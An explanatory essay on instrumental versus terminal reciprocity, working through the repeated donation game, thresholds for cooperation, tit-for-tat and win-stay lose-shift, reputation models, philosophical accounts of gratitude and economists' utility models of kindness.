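# Instrumental and terminal reciprocity in repeated games and learned agents

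## What is the difference between repaying a favour for gain and for its own sake?

Reciprocity is the tendency to answer kindness with kindness and harm with harm. It helps explain why people who have no family tie or contract still do things for one another. Computer scientists now look for it in language models and in programs that learn by trial and error. The same returned favour can have different motives. An agent may repay help because it expects to benefit later from doing so, which is instrumental reciprocity, or because it values repaying the one who helped, which is terminal reciprocity (economists mostly call it intrinsic). While a relationship continues, the two motives can produce identical conduct.

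David Hume described both kinds of repayment in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two farmers' corn ripens a day apart, and each would profit if they worked both harvests together. Neither cares for the other or trusts the other's gratitude, so each works alone and both lose their crops. Hume thought a man could learn to help a neighbour he has no kindness for, because he foresees that the neighbour will return the service in the hope of another. He added that friends also do each other services with no prospect of advantage, and that a friend may make a return "without any view but that of recompensing my past services". He thought promises exist to distinguish self-interested exchange from services between friends, and that whoever makes a promise risks never being trusted again if he breaks it.

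If the second farmer goes to his neighbour's field the next morning to return the help he received, a passer-by could not tell whether he is doing it for gain or for its own sake.

### The favour as a game

The standard way to make the problem exact is the donation game. Two players each decide, independently, whether to pay a cost c that gives the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c. Paying is cooperating and declining to pay is defecting. Let b = 3 and c = 1, so that a day's help costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the neighbour. A player's own payoff is then:

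| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

A player always gets 1 more by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The game therefore belongs to the wider family of prisoner's dilemmas, in which defection is each player's best choice but mutual defection is worse for both than mutual cooperation. Each act of cooperation adds b − c = 2 to the pair's total. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that as the cost c approaches the benefit b, this surplus vanishes and cooperation becomes a pure transfer from one player to the other.

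One play of the table is a round. Favours and returns need several rounds, and the usual assumption is that each round has a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, of being followed by another. If δ is 0.8, a relationship lasts five rounds on average, and the players never know that they have reached the last. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) explain in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that δ can also stand for a discount factor. A player who is certain to meet the partner again, but who values each future payoff at 0.8 of the one before, faces the same calculation. This calculation changes in a known last round, which is a round that the player knows is the final one with this partner.

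A strategy specifies what a player will do in any round, given everything that has happened so far. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts tit-for-tat's win in the computer tournament to which Robert Axelrod invited rival strategies. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for ever. If the partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, tit-for-tat defects once and resumes cooperating, while grim trigger never cooperates again.

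Both strategies are forms of direct reciprocity, in which the person who received help repays the person who gave it. In indirect reciprocity, a third party repays the helper. For example, the farmer helps his neighbour, and a villager who hears about it helps the farmer later.

Even a player's strategy is hard to infer from behaviour. Rossetti and Hilbe note that if two players have cooperated in every round, each could be using tit-for-tat or grim trigger, or simply always cooperating. Only a defection, perhaps an accidental one, reveals the difference. Motive is harder still to infer, because an observer could know for certain that a player follows tit-for-tat and still not know why. Evolutionary models mostly leave motive out on purpose, since they are used to study which strategies can survive in a given environment, whatever the individuals feel or value.

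### Paul and Marsha

*Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey by the economist Sobel (2005), gave the definitions that most later work follows. Instrumental reciprocity is responding to kindness with kindness in order to sustain a profitable long-term relationship or gain a profitable reputation as a reliable associate. Intrinsic reciprocity is a property of a person's preferences, meaning that how much they value someone else's consumption depends on how that other person has behaved and is expected to behave. Someone with these preferences will give up some of their own consumption to benefit people who are kind, which Sobel calls constructive reciprocity, or to hurt people who are unkind, which he calls destructive reciprocity.

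His main example is an act of retaliation. Paul, a high-ranking executive, has worked for a company for more than ten years when business turns bad and his boss, Marsha, dismisses him. On his last day he destroys vital documents, and he then sabotages computer files for six months until the company catches him. The sabotage takes time, earns him no pay and risks a criminal penalty.

If Paul's motive is instrumental, the sabotage has to benefit him later. Marsha has already dismissed him, so the benefit will probably have to come from third parties, such as friends or future employers who think better of a man who cannot be pushed around. He should therefore be less likely to do it if he is older, because he would have fewer working years left in which to benefit. People also need to know that he did it, because anonymous sabotage would not improve his reputation. He need not care whether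 Marsha had any choice about the dismissal.

Terminal reciprocity gives nearly the reverse pattern. Paul is answering an insult, so it should matter a great deal whether Marsha was free to choose, while his age should make no particular difference. He would be less inclined to punish her if he thought she had no option but to let him go, or if she had built up goodwill over the years and treated him well before the end. He may want the world to hear that something bad has happened to the company, since the news itself hurts Marsha, but he gains nothing from having his own name attached to it.

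These predictions come from simple versions of each account, and a theorist can adjust either one. For instance, one could argue that future employers admire retaliation only against a boss who acted freely, in which case Marsha's discretion matters on the instrumental account too. Sobel concedes the general point: "Rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible." The example still shows that the motives have different practical consequences. If Marsha believes that former employees act for gain, she will work on their incentives after they leave, whereas if she believes they are repaying her, she will change how she treats employees while they still work for her.

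Researchers use different terms for similar ideas. The economist Herbert Gintis called the instrumental kind weak reciprocity and used strong reciprocity for what Sobel calls intrinsic. Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, prefer "strategic" and "non-strategic". Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, add that the instrumental kind looks forward and the intrinsic kind looks backward, which is perhaps the easiest way to remember them. "Strong reciprocity" can also refer to behaviour, meaning reciprocating in every round, including a known last round. Its counterpart is reputation building, which means reciprocating while the game continues and defecting in a known last round. Terminal reciprocity would produce the strong pattern, at least when the wish to repay outweighs the payoff given up, but other things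 could produce it too.

### Five explanations of one return

At least five explanations fit the farmer who walks over to his neighbour's field.

The farmer may help because he expects to gain. He gives up 1 today to protect benefits of 3 in future harvests. This reasoning can be sound. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a strategy a "partner" if it is never the first to defect and can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. Anyone who faces such a strategy maximises his own payoff by cooperating throughout. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both qualify when future payoffs matter enough, so a farmer who faces either one has reason to help even if he feels no goodwill.

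In terminal reciprocity, a person helps his neighbour because the neighbour helped him yesterday. He would give up 1 unit of payoff to help even if he were moving away next week, but he would stay at home if his neighbour had done so yesterday.

The farmer might also help out of unconditional altruism. In that case he values his neighbour's harvest and would have helped even if the neighbour had not helped him yesterday. His help looks like repayment only because his own corn ripened first, so the neighbour's turn to help came first.

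A fourth explanation is that the farmer returns the favour because of what it revealed about his neighbour. He likes to be good to good people, and yesterday he learned that his neighbour is one. Sobel credits the formal version to David Levine, whose 1998 model has people put more weight on the payoffs of altruistic people and infer from conduct who they are. This differs slightly from terminal reciprocity because the favour counts as evidence of character. A farmer who had known his neighbour's character for thirty years would learn nothing from one more day's help, so he would have no new reason to respond. A farmer who was still learning about his neighbour should respond just as warmly after watching him help somebody else. *Rethinking Reciprocity*, by Malmendier and colleagues, also distinguishes responding to a kind act from responding to a benevolent nature, and reports that economists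 have still not agreed on the right model of the motives.

Or he may be acting out of habit. He learned to return help as a boy, in a village where people who do so have nearly always benefited, and he now does it without calculating. Such a cached habit forms because of past gains and can outlast them. Rand and Nowak, in *Human cooperation* (2013), explain some otherwise puzzling cooperation as people carrying over strategies they learned in dealings where reciprocity did benefit them. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) disagree. They found that intuition had only small effects, which varied with the context, and they attribute cooperation in one-off encounters mainly to a widespread preference for strong reciprocity.

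Habit is the hardest of the five motives to identify because it can look like either of the main two. It looks like terminal reciprocity when the farmer keeps repaying after there is nothing left to gain, but it may also look like calculation. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens designed games in which reciprocating only while future interaction remained possible was a mistake for anyone maximising their own payoff, whatever they believed about the other player. It was still one of the cooperative strategies that subjects used most often. Reciprocating only when there is a prospect of future interaction is therefore weak evidence that someone has calculated what that interaction is worth.

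### History in the strategy and history in the utility

An agent's behaviour can depend on how others have treated it even if the agent does not care how it was treated. Game theorists separate a player's strategy, which determines what the player does, from its utility function, which ranks the outcomes the player is trying to bring about. The strategy can depend on the history of play even when the utility function does not.

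A player who wants only her own payoff may still play tit-for-tat. Her choice in each round depends on her partner's last move, but what she wants stays the same. In Sobel's treatment of repeated games, history matters to her only because it changes what she expects her partner to do next. Learning agents can also arrive at rules that depend on history when their reward does not. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), two learning agents that remember one round play the repeated donation game, and the reward in each round depends only on that round's moves. Tit-for-tat is always unstable in this setting, but when the agents rarely experiment, mutual grim trigger and mutual defection are both among the patterns in which each agent's rule is a best response to the other's.

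Suppose an agent's utility in a round is its own payoff plus w times its partner's payoff, where w measures how much the agent cares about its partner and can depend on their history. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. With no future rounds to consider, cooperating is therefore worthwhile when 3w is greater than 1, or w is greater than one third.

A purely self-interested player always has w = 0. Even if she has followed tit-for-tat for years, she defects in a known last round, because cooperating would lower her payoff by 1 and bring her nothing. A terminal reciprocator's w changes with the partner's behaviour. Suppose it is one half after the partner has helped and zero after the partner has refused. This agent also copies its partner's last move, and it continues to do so in the last round, because returning help is then worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to it.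 An unconditional altruist has w fixed at one half and cooperates whether the partner has helped or refused. In Levine's model, w depends on the partner's character, so the agent's taste stays the same while history changes its estimate of that character. An agent acting from habit makes no such comparison when it chooses, and a value of w fitted to its behaviour would describe the habit without identifying a motive.

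The motive for repaying a favour starts to matter when the partner can no longer reward or punish, whether because of retirement, a final transaction or death. Until then, a self-interested player and a terminal reciprocator may both cooperate every time, and someone who depends on them has little reason to ask which is which. Sobel observes that self-interest often does surface at the end of relationships, but also that some employees do not shirk as retirement approaches and that families stand by dying relatives. A theory based purely on future gain can explain such people only awkwardly. Reuben and Suetens point out that people who design policies and institutions to promote cooperation need to know how common each motive is. Instrumental cooperation lasts only as long as there is a future to protect, while terminal reciprocity, including the wish to retaliate, can continue after the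 partner has lost all power to reward it.

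## How much reciprocity can future payoffs explain?

Suppose the second farmer cares only about his own harvests. Whether he should return his neighbour's help then depends on how likely the two are to need each other again. The repeated donation game gives an exact figure for how likely this must be for him to return the help.

### How much future is enough

Game theorists label the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. In the donation game, these are b, b − c, 0 and −c, which for the farmers are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

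Take a player whose partner uses grim trigger. If she cooperates in every round, she collects R now, R again if there is a next round, and so on:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If she defects now, she collects T once. Her partner then defects for ever, so the best she can do afterwards is to defect too and collect P in each round:

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

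δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the donation game, T − R is c and T − P is b, so the condition is δ ≥ c/b, or 1/3 for the farmers. If δ is 0.8, cooperating throughout is worth 10 and defecting is worth 3. If δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 2.5, which is less than 3, so a self-interested player defects.

The condition can also be written as δb ≥ c, which means that what a player gives up today must not exceed the benefit tomorrow, weighted by the chance that tomorrow comes. Future payoffs therefore limit how large a favour a self-interested player will do. At δ = 0.8, a self-interested farmer would give up at most 2.4 to provide help worth 3 to his neighbour. Cabral and colleagues prove something similar for a game in which favours vary in size from round to round. In the best equilibrium that self-interested players can sustain, the largest sacrifice a player accepts grows with δ, and it is zero when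 δ is zero.

No strategy can sustain full cooperation below the threshold. A player can always guarantee herself 0 by defecting, so the harshest possible punishment is perpetual defection, and below the threshold even that doesn't deter her. The change at the threshold is abrupt. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma whose threshold is one half. The only equilibrium below one half is for both players to defect in every round, but many others exist at one half.

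### The folk theorem

The threat behind grim trigger can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the single round. They keep to the arrangement until someone breaks it, then play the single-round equilibrium from then on. The folk theorem is the broader claim that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above what each could guarantee alone. Fudenberg and Maskin proved it for two players who discount the future, using punishments that last a limited time and restart if anyone departs from them. In the donation game, a player can guarantee 0, which is also the single-round equilibrium payoff, so the two results apply to the same payoffs.

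Future payoffs can explain a lot of reciprocity. If one farmer helps every day and the other helps every second day, the first averages 0.5 a day and the second 2.5. Both do better than the 0 they would get if neither helped, so patient farmers can sustain this unequal arrangement with the same threat that sustains the equal one. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for every value of δ. Rasmusen (1992) remarks that the folk theorem has many versions because "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" each need defining, but all the versions leave open which equilibrium the players will reach.

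Cabral and colleagues equate the logic of instrumental reciprocity with that of the folk theorem. If they are right, future payoffs explain how reciprocity could benefit a selfish person, but not why two particular farmers reciprocate when ignoring each other for years would also have been an equilibrium, or why they settled on equal terms.

Simulations suggest a large gap between possible and actual cooperation. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) simulates a population of 50 players who imitate whichever strategies earned more. The players met for infinitely many rounds, so the future counted as much as possible, and each could react only to the partner's last move. They cooperated 37.5% of the time in a donation game with the farmers' numbers, b = 3 and c = 1, and 74.1% of the time when b was 5. Both games easily clear the c/b threshold.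 Cooperation in the b = 3 game rose to 64.4% when players could also respond to a defection in one game by defecting in the other, which gave defectors more to lose. Clearing the threshold makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but how often they cooperate depends on many other factors.

### Why a payoff maximiser would not play tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat looks like the natural way to turn self-interest into reciprocity, and the c/b threshold applies again against a partner who uses it. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 3 and then −1, instead of 2 in each round. Defecting is therefore unprofitable when 3 − δ ≤ 2 + 2δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3. Longer runs of defection give the same threshold.

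This shows only that two players who both use tit-for-tat have no reason to start defecting, assuming each would retaliate. Sobel points out that in the simplest repeated games the threat of punishment deters the offence, so nobody ever sees the punishment. To test whether a selfish player would actually retaliate, game theorists require subgame perfection, which means the strategy must be a best reply after every possible history, including those that never occur when both players follow their strategies.

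Suppose both farmers use tit-for-tat and have always cooperated, until one fails to cooperate once, perhaps because he is ill. The next day he will cooperate again, because he copies the other farmer's last move. If the wronged farmer retaliates that day, he gets 3. The day after, he cooperates while his partner copies the retaliation, so he gets −1, and the two keep alternating forever. If he forgives the lapse instead, both cooperate from then on.

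| | Today | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 6.1 |
| Forgive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

In general, retaliating is worth (b − δc)/(1 − δ²) and forgiving is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ² gives b − δc for retaliating and (b − c)(1 + δ) for forgiving. Forgiving is worth more whenever δb > c, or δ > c/b.

That is the same condition under which tit-for-tat deters a selfish partner, so whenever the future matters enough for the threat to work, carrying out the threat is a mistake. The same problem arises if both farmers defected yesterday. Tit-for-tat then requires them to keep defecting forever, earning 0 a day, but either could do better by cooperating once, which loses 1 that day but starts the alternation.

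At δ = 1/3 exactly, retaliating and forgiving are both worth 3. In *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) show that tit-for-tat can be subgame perfect only when the discount factor happens to make every possible sequence of moves an equally good reply to it. They call this equilibrium accidental. Their main result covers any pair of deterministic strategies in which at least one player responds only to the partner's past moves and not to her own. If such a pair remains subgame perfect when the discount factor shifts slightly, both players defect in every round.

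If Beth's rule depends only on what Alan has done, Alan faces the same rule from her today whether she cooperated or defected yesterday, so his best reply must be worth the same to him in both cases. If the two values agree over a range of discount factors, the two futures must be identical round by round. Beth's move yesterday then made no difference to anything she will receive later, so she had no reason to give up the higher immediate payoff from defecting.

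Occasional mistakes make reciprocity even harder to explain by future payoffs. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) analyses players who remember only one round and sometimes make a move they didn't intend. For these players, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, and the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to always defect. In the evolutionary model of *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), when players use deterministic rules of this kind, any error rate above zero removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation.

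People who retaliate do not necessarily value retaliation itself. The calculation assumes that the wronged farmer knows his partner uses tit-for-tat and will cooperate again if forgiven. If he suspects that his partner will keep shirking until someone punishes him, retaliation may be the selfish choice. Real people rarely know each other's strategies, so a single act of retaliation in a continuing relationship is fairly weak evidence of motive. Still, future payoffs do not fully explain tit-for-tat, because a person who retaliates while believing that forgiveness would restore cooperation is giving up payoff. That choice must have another explanation, such as a taste for repaying harm or a habit.

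### Strategies that a selfish player would carry out

Grim trigger, as usually stated, has a similar but easily repaired flaw. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* consider a player who has defected once against a partner who has not. Her partner will now defect forever, but she cooperates in the next round under her own rule, which responds only to his defections, and gets the sucker's payoff. This is fixed if a single defection by either player makes both defect forever. The rule is then subgame perfect at the original threshold, but extremely unforgiving.

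Win-stay lose-shift also restores cooperation after a lapse. A player who uses it repeats her last move if it earned her T or R, and switches if it earned her P or S. Suppose two farmers both use it and one lapses. He earns 3, which counts as a win, so he defects again. His neighbour earns −1 and switches to defection. The next day both get 0, so both switch, and they cooperate again two days after the lapse.

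The wronged farmer has a selfish reason to carry out this punishment. His partner is going to defect today in any case, so helping would cost him 1 and would also delay the return to cooperation by a day. What remains to check is whether the punishment deters. A lapse brings c in extra payoff today, and tomorrow it replaces a payoff of b − c with 0. It is unprofitable when c ≤ δ(b − c), that is, when

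δ ≥ c/(b − c)

For the farmers this is 1/2, so cooperation with forgiveness needs a longer future than under grim trigger, where 1/3 suffices. If help cost 2 and brought 3, no future would be long enough, because a farmer who lapsed would gain 2 today and lose at most 1 tomorrow. This agrees with the requirement in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) that 2R exceed T + P, which in the donation game means that b must exceed 2c. Where the condition holds, the strategy can do very well. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) that it was unexpectedly successful in their evolutionary simulations, which included mutation and random variation in play.

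Future payoffs can therefore support cooperation with credible punishment, but the strategies that achieve this don't simply return kindness for kindness. Under win-stay lose-shift, a player who lapses defects a second time, even though his partner has just helped him. If his neighbour always helps, he exploits that neighbour for ever, since each defection is a win. Against someone who never helps, he tries helping again every other day and loses 1 each time. The strategy works because each player's next move depends on his own conduct as well as his partner's. Kalai and colleagues' result requires this dependence, but the simple idea of repaying others leaves it out.

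### When both players know which round is last

Everything above assumes that another round is always possible. Suppose instead that the farmers know they will both move away after exactly five harvests. At the fifth harvest, neither can gain anything later by helping, so both defect. At the fourth, both know they will defect at the fifth whatever happens now, so defecting has no later consequences and both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier harvest back to the first. It leaves each farmer with 0, whereas an open-ended relationship of the same average length, with δ at 0.8, was worth 10 to each.

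The same reasoning undermines threats. *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, in which a chain store faces a possible new competitor in each of its markets in turn. The store wants a reputation for fighting entrants, but everyone knows that it will not fight the last one, because there will be no later entrants to deter. It therefore has no reason to fight in the second-to-last market either, and so on back to the first.

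Cooperation also eventually breaks down in evolutionary models of finitely repeated games. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) argued that cooperation did well in Axelrod's best-known simulation because of restrictions on which strategies could take part. When the finite game's true equilibria were restored, cooperation could flourish for long periods, but other strategies eventually exploited and eliminated it.

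Even so, people in experiments often cooperate for a while. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) tried to explain this without giving up rational self-interest. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, they assumed that one player has a small doubt about the other.

Suppose she thinks there is a probability p, say 5%, that her partner can only play tit-for-tat. In fact he is an ordinary selfish player. If he ever defects in the round after she cooperates, she learns this for certain, and by backward induction both defect and get 0 from then on. Defecting can therefore earn him at most a single payoff of 3.

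Meanwhile, she can cooperate until he first defects and then defect for the rest of the game. With probability p he really is a tit-for-tat player, and she earns 2 in every remaining round. Otherwise, at worst, she loses 1 in a single round. With n rounds left, her expected payoff is at least 2pn − 1, which is 9 for p = 5% and n = 100.

He can share in this by imitating a tit-for-tat player, since someone who copies the partner's moves never ends up more than 4 behind her. He keeps imitating as long as enough rounds remain for his share of future cooperation to be worth more than the 3 he could gain today. With the farmers' payoffs, Kreps and colleagues' formula guarantees that he will do so whenever more than 5/p + 2 rounds remain, which is 102 rounds for a 5% doubt.

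The guarantee is loose, by the paper's own account, and a selfish player may well cooperate for longer. The number of rounds in which anybody defects has a ceiling that depends on p and not on the length of the game. In a game of a thousand rounds, cooperation can fill roughly the first 900, provided that the players do not settle on an equilibrium that is worse for one of them and better for neither. A selfish partner still defects in the last round.

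So the selfish man behaves like a reciprocator because the other player thinks he might be one. In the main version of the model, the reciprocator is a sort of automaton that can only play tit-for-tat, but Kreps and colleagues note that their results also hold if he is a person whose own payoffs make tit-for-tat his best strategy whatever the other player does. Such a person is a terminal reciprocator. Instrumental reciprocity here depends on a belief in the terminal kind, but that belief can be false. The other player may even know that he is selfish. If he is not sure that she knows, he will keep up the act, and she will pretend to believe it because she benefits too.

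They also considered a milder doubt, perhaps closer to ordinary life. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other "enjoys" mutual cooperation and would rather have it than exploit someone. This can also sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but the result is more fragile because both players must be in doubt about each other. If everyone knows for certain that one of them would rather exploit, cooperation unravels from the end as before. Even with doubt on both sides, there are other equilibria in which long-run cooperation never develops.

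Fudenberg and Maskin point out that this kind of model can produce practically any outcome the folk theorem allows, depending on what kind of irrational partner the players suspect, however faint the suspicion. For example, a tiny chance that the partner insists on the lopsided bargain would support that bargain. The model predicts reciprocity because the suspected type is a reciprocator, so a theorist has to explain why people would suspect that type in particular. The obvious explanation is that they have met reciprocators before. Guttman tries to account for the suspicion in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* by putting rational players and tit-for-tat players into the same evolutionary model, so that the uncertainty arises within the model and doesn't have to be assumed.

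*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to stop the unravelling, without any doubt about the partner. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Few real relationships meet that standard. A selfish farmer could therefore cooperate for most of a finite relationship even if nobody believes in true reciprocators. An observer who wants to infer the farmer's motive from the last round has to be sure that the farmer knew it was the last.

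### Reputation among strangers

In indirect reciprocity, the helper may never meet the recipient again, so a selfish person has reason to help only if it affects how others will treat him later. Nowak and Sigmund modelled this in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). Each person has a public score that rises when he helps and falls when he refuses, and people help only those whose scores are high enough.

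A stripped-down version gives a familiar threshold. Let q be the chance that a person knows the record of whoever needs help, and let everyone help unless they know that the other is a defector. Someone who follows this rule pays c when it is his turn to help and receives b when he needs help, for a total of b − c. A defector in the same village pays nothing and receives b only from people who do not know his record, which is worth (1 − q)b. Helping pays better when b − c exceeds (1 − q)b, or

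q > c/b

For the farmers, this value is again 1/3. Direct reciprocity requires that the partner be likely enough to return, while indirect reciprocity requires that others be likely enough to hear how a player acted.

Image scoring has the same problem as tit-for-tat. It depends on people refusing to help defectors, but the score records only that a person refused, not whom he refused. Suppose a villager with a good record meets a known cheat. If he turns the cheat away, he saves 1 but damages his own record, and the next time he needs help he loses 3 with probability q. If q is above 1/3, he does better to help the cheat. The condition that makes a good record worth having therefore also makes it against his interest to punish anyone. A selfish villager should look after his own score and ignore everyone else's. If all villagers do that, cheats get helped like everyone else and a good record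 is worth nothing.

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pressed this objection in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001). They favoured a rule based on standing, an idea from the economist Robert Sugden. Everyone starts in good standing. A person loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. The villager can now turn the cheat away, save his 1 and keep his reputation, so refusing is both the selfish choice and the punishing one. Leimar and Hammerstein found that this rule usually beats image scoring and can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone has adopted it, a few players with a different rule cannot spread.

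Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched more systematically in *How should we define goodness?* (2004). They considered rules that assign a person a good or bad reputation based on his action, his reputation at the time and the recipient's reputation. They paired each rule with the possible ways of acting on reputations. Eight combinations were both stable and highly cooperative. In all eight, helping a good person earns a good reputation, refusing to help a good person earns a bad one, and a good person who refuses to help a bad person remains good.

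To judge a refusal under these rules, an onlooker has to know the standing of the person refused, which depends on some earlier encounter that the onlooker may have missed or heard about wrongly. Two honest witnesses can therefore disagree about whether the villager who refused was punishing a cheat or was cheating. If nobody can find out what he did, q is 0, and a villager who cares only about his own payoff has no reason to help a stranger.

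## What does it mean to value repayment for its own sake?

A villager may help a stranger when nobody will find out, and a farmer may return a favour at a harvest he knows is the last. Neither gains anything later. Their motive is called terminal reciprocity, but the term doesn't specify what they value or which acts prompt them to repay. Philosophers have approached this through gratitude, and economists through utility functions. Both have trouble with favours whose givers expected to profit from them.

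### Gratitude, debts and hopes

A person can be grateful that the rain held off, or grateful to a neighbour for bringing in the corn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* treats the first attitude as mere gladness. Gratitude proper is a response to someone who did something beneficial, and most philosophers think the benefactor must have acted intentionally. Whether the help succeeds matters less, since a neighbour who gives up his day to help still seems to deserve thanks if a storm ruins the corn.

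A grateful person believes that his benefactor acted well, wishes her well in return, tells her so, and is inclined to do her a favor later. He should also be more reluctant to harm her than to harm a stranger. The entry's example is a businessman who is driving his competitors out of business by fair means and discovers that one of them once made a great sacrifice for him. He is hardly grateful if this discovery makes no difference to him.

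Gratitude differs from paying a debt because a debtor owes a set amount, while a grateful person has a lot of freedom over what to do in return and when. Some philosophers argue that a grateful person should avoid returning a benefit too soon, or returning one too similar in kind or value, because the benefactor could take it as payment and so as a refusal of the gift. By that standard, tit-for-tat looks more like settling an account than showing gratitude, because it returns the identical favour at the first opportunity.

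The giver can also turn a gift into a loan. Weiss (1985) argues that someone who confers a benefit to gain a claim to a return is lending. Berger (1975), and later McConnell and Manela, hold that this intention may reduce or eliminate the gratitude owed. Most philosophers still allow the benefactor to have motives besides goodwill, since nearly all motives are mixed.

Virtually all philosophers agree that a beneficiary who repays only out of prudence, to keep the favours coming or to avoid a reputation for ingratitude, falls short of gratitude. Walker (1980–81) considers a man who could do his benefactor a good turn in secret, but loses all interest once he realises that he will get no credit. The man lacks something that gratitude requires, so gratitude can't consist only of wanting to display it. Walker suggests that a grateful person acts mainly because doing so will advance the benefactor's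 interests.

In *Gratitude, Self-Interest, and Love*, Berkovski rejects the idea of gratitude as proportionate repayment. If goodwill is love, he argues, it should require no reward. If it is only disinterested concern, it can occur in reciprocal relationships, but gratitude has no place in those either. If he is right, terminal reciprocity shouldn't be called gratitude. But people could still be willing to give up payoff to repay a kindness, which is all the economists' definition requires.

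### A weight on the partner's payoff

Walker's suggestion translates almost directly into a utility function. Suppose Alan has had his chance to help Beth with her harvest, and she now decides whether to help with his, knowing that they will never deal with each other again. She maximises

own payoff + λ × Alan's payoff

Here λ is the weight w, but it rises with Alan's past kindness. A simple rule is λ = α + ρk, where α is Beth's goodwill towards anybody, k is 1 if Alan helped her and −1 if he refused, and ρ is how strongly she responds to his treatment of her.

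As with w, Beth helps if λ exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 here. A selfish player facing grim trigger helps only if δ is at least c/b, so concern for the partner can motivate helping just as concern for the future does in a continuing relationship.

If α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.4, λ is 0.5 after help and −0.3 after a refusal. With these values, Beth will accept a loss to do harm as well as to repay help. If Alan refused her, she would give up 0.5 to destroy corn worth 2 to him, because his loss is worth 0.6 to her. An unconditional altruist has ρ = 0 and a high α.

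Someone can also value repayment and still not repay. At λ = 0.2, returning the help is worth 0.6 to Beth and costs her 1, so she defects in the last round just as a selfish person would. Her motive still affects what she does earlier. Suppose that Alan uses grim trigger and λ stays at 0.2 as long as he helps. Cooperating throughout gives Beth 2 + 2λ in each round. Defecting gives her 3 − λ once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

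(2 + 2λ)/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 − λ

which rearranges to δ ≥ (1 − 3λ)/(3 − λ). At λ = 0 this is the familiar 1/3, and at λ = 0.2 it is only 1/7. A weak taste for repaying can therefore sustain cooperation in a relationship too short for pure self-interest, even though it never shows in a last round.

### How economists measure kindness

So far k has recorded only whether Alan helped. That is crude, because he might have helped by accident, under orders or as an investment.

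Matthew Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) measures kindness by intentions. Alan's act is kind if, given what he believes Beth will do, he leaves her with more than a fair benchmark. In a version from Netzer and Schmutzler's *Rotten Kids with Bad Intentions* (2010), the benchmark can be the midpoint between the most and the least that Alan could have left her, counting only efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if Alan could not have made one of them better off without making the other worse off.

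In a single round of the donation game with simultaneous moves, if Alan expects Beth to help, he can leave her with 2 by helping or −1 by refusing. The midpoint is 0.5, so helping has a kindness of 1.5 and refusing a kindness of −1.5. In this version, λ is y, Beth's personal concern for reciprocity, times the kindness she perceives. If she expects Alan to help, λ is 1.5y, and she helps too when y exceeds 2/9. If she expects him to refuse, λ is −1.5y, and she refuses whatever the value of y. Two people who care a lot about reciprocity can therefore end up in mutual kindness or mutual hostility, depending on what each expects of the other.

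Intentions also explain why freedom of choice matters. If Marsha had no alternative to dismissing Paul, the benchmark for judging her kindness equals what he got, so the dismissal was neither kind nor unkind.

Rabin's model covers two players who move at the same time. *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004) extends the approach to games in which players take turns, and lets their judgements of each other change during play. It also uses a different notion of efficiency, which matters a great deal for profitable favours.

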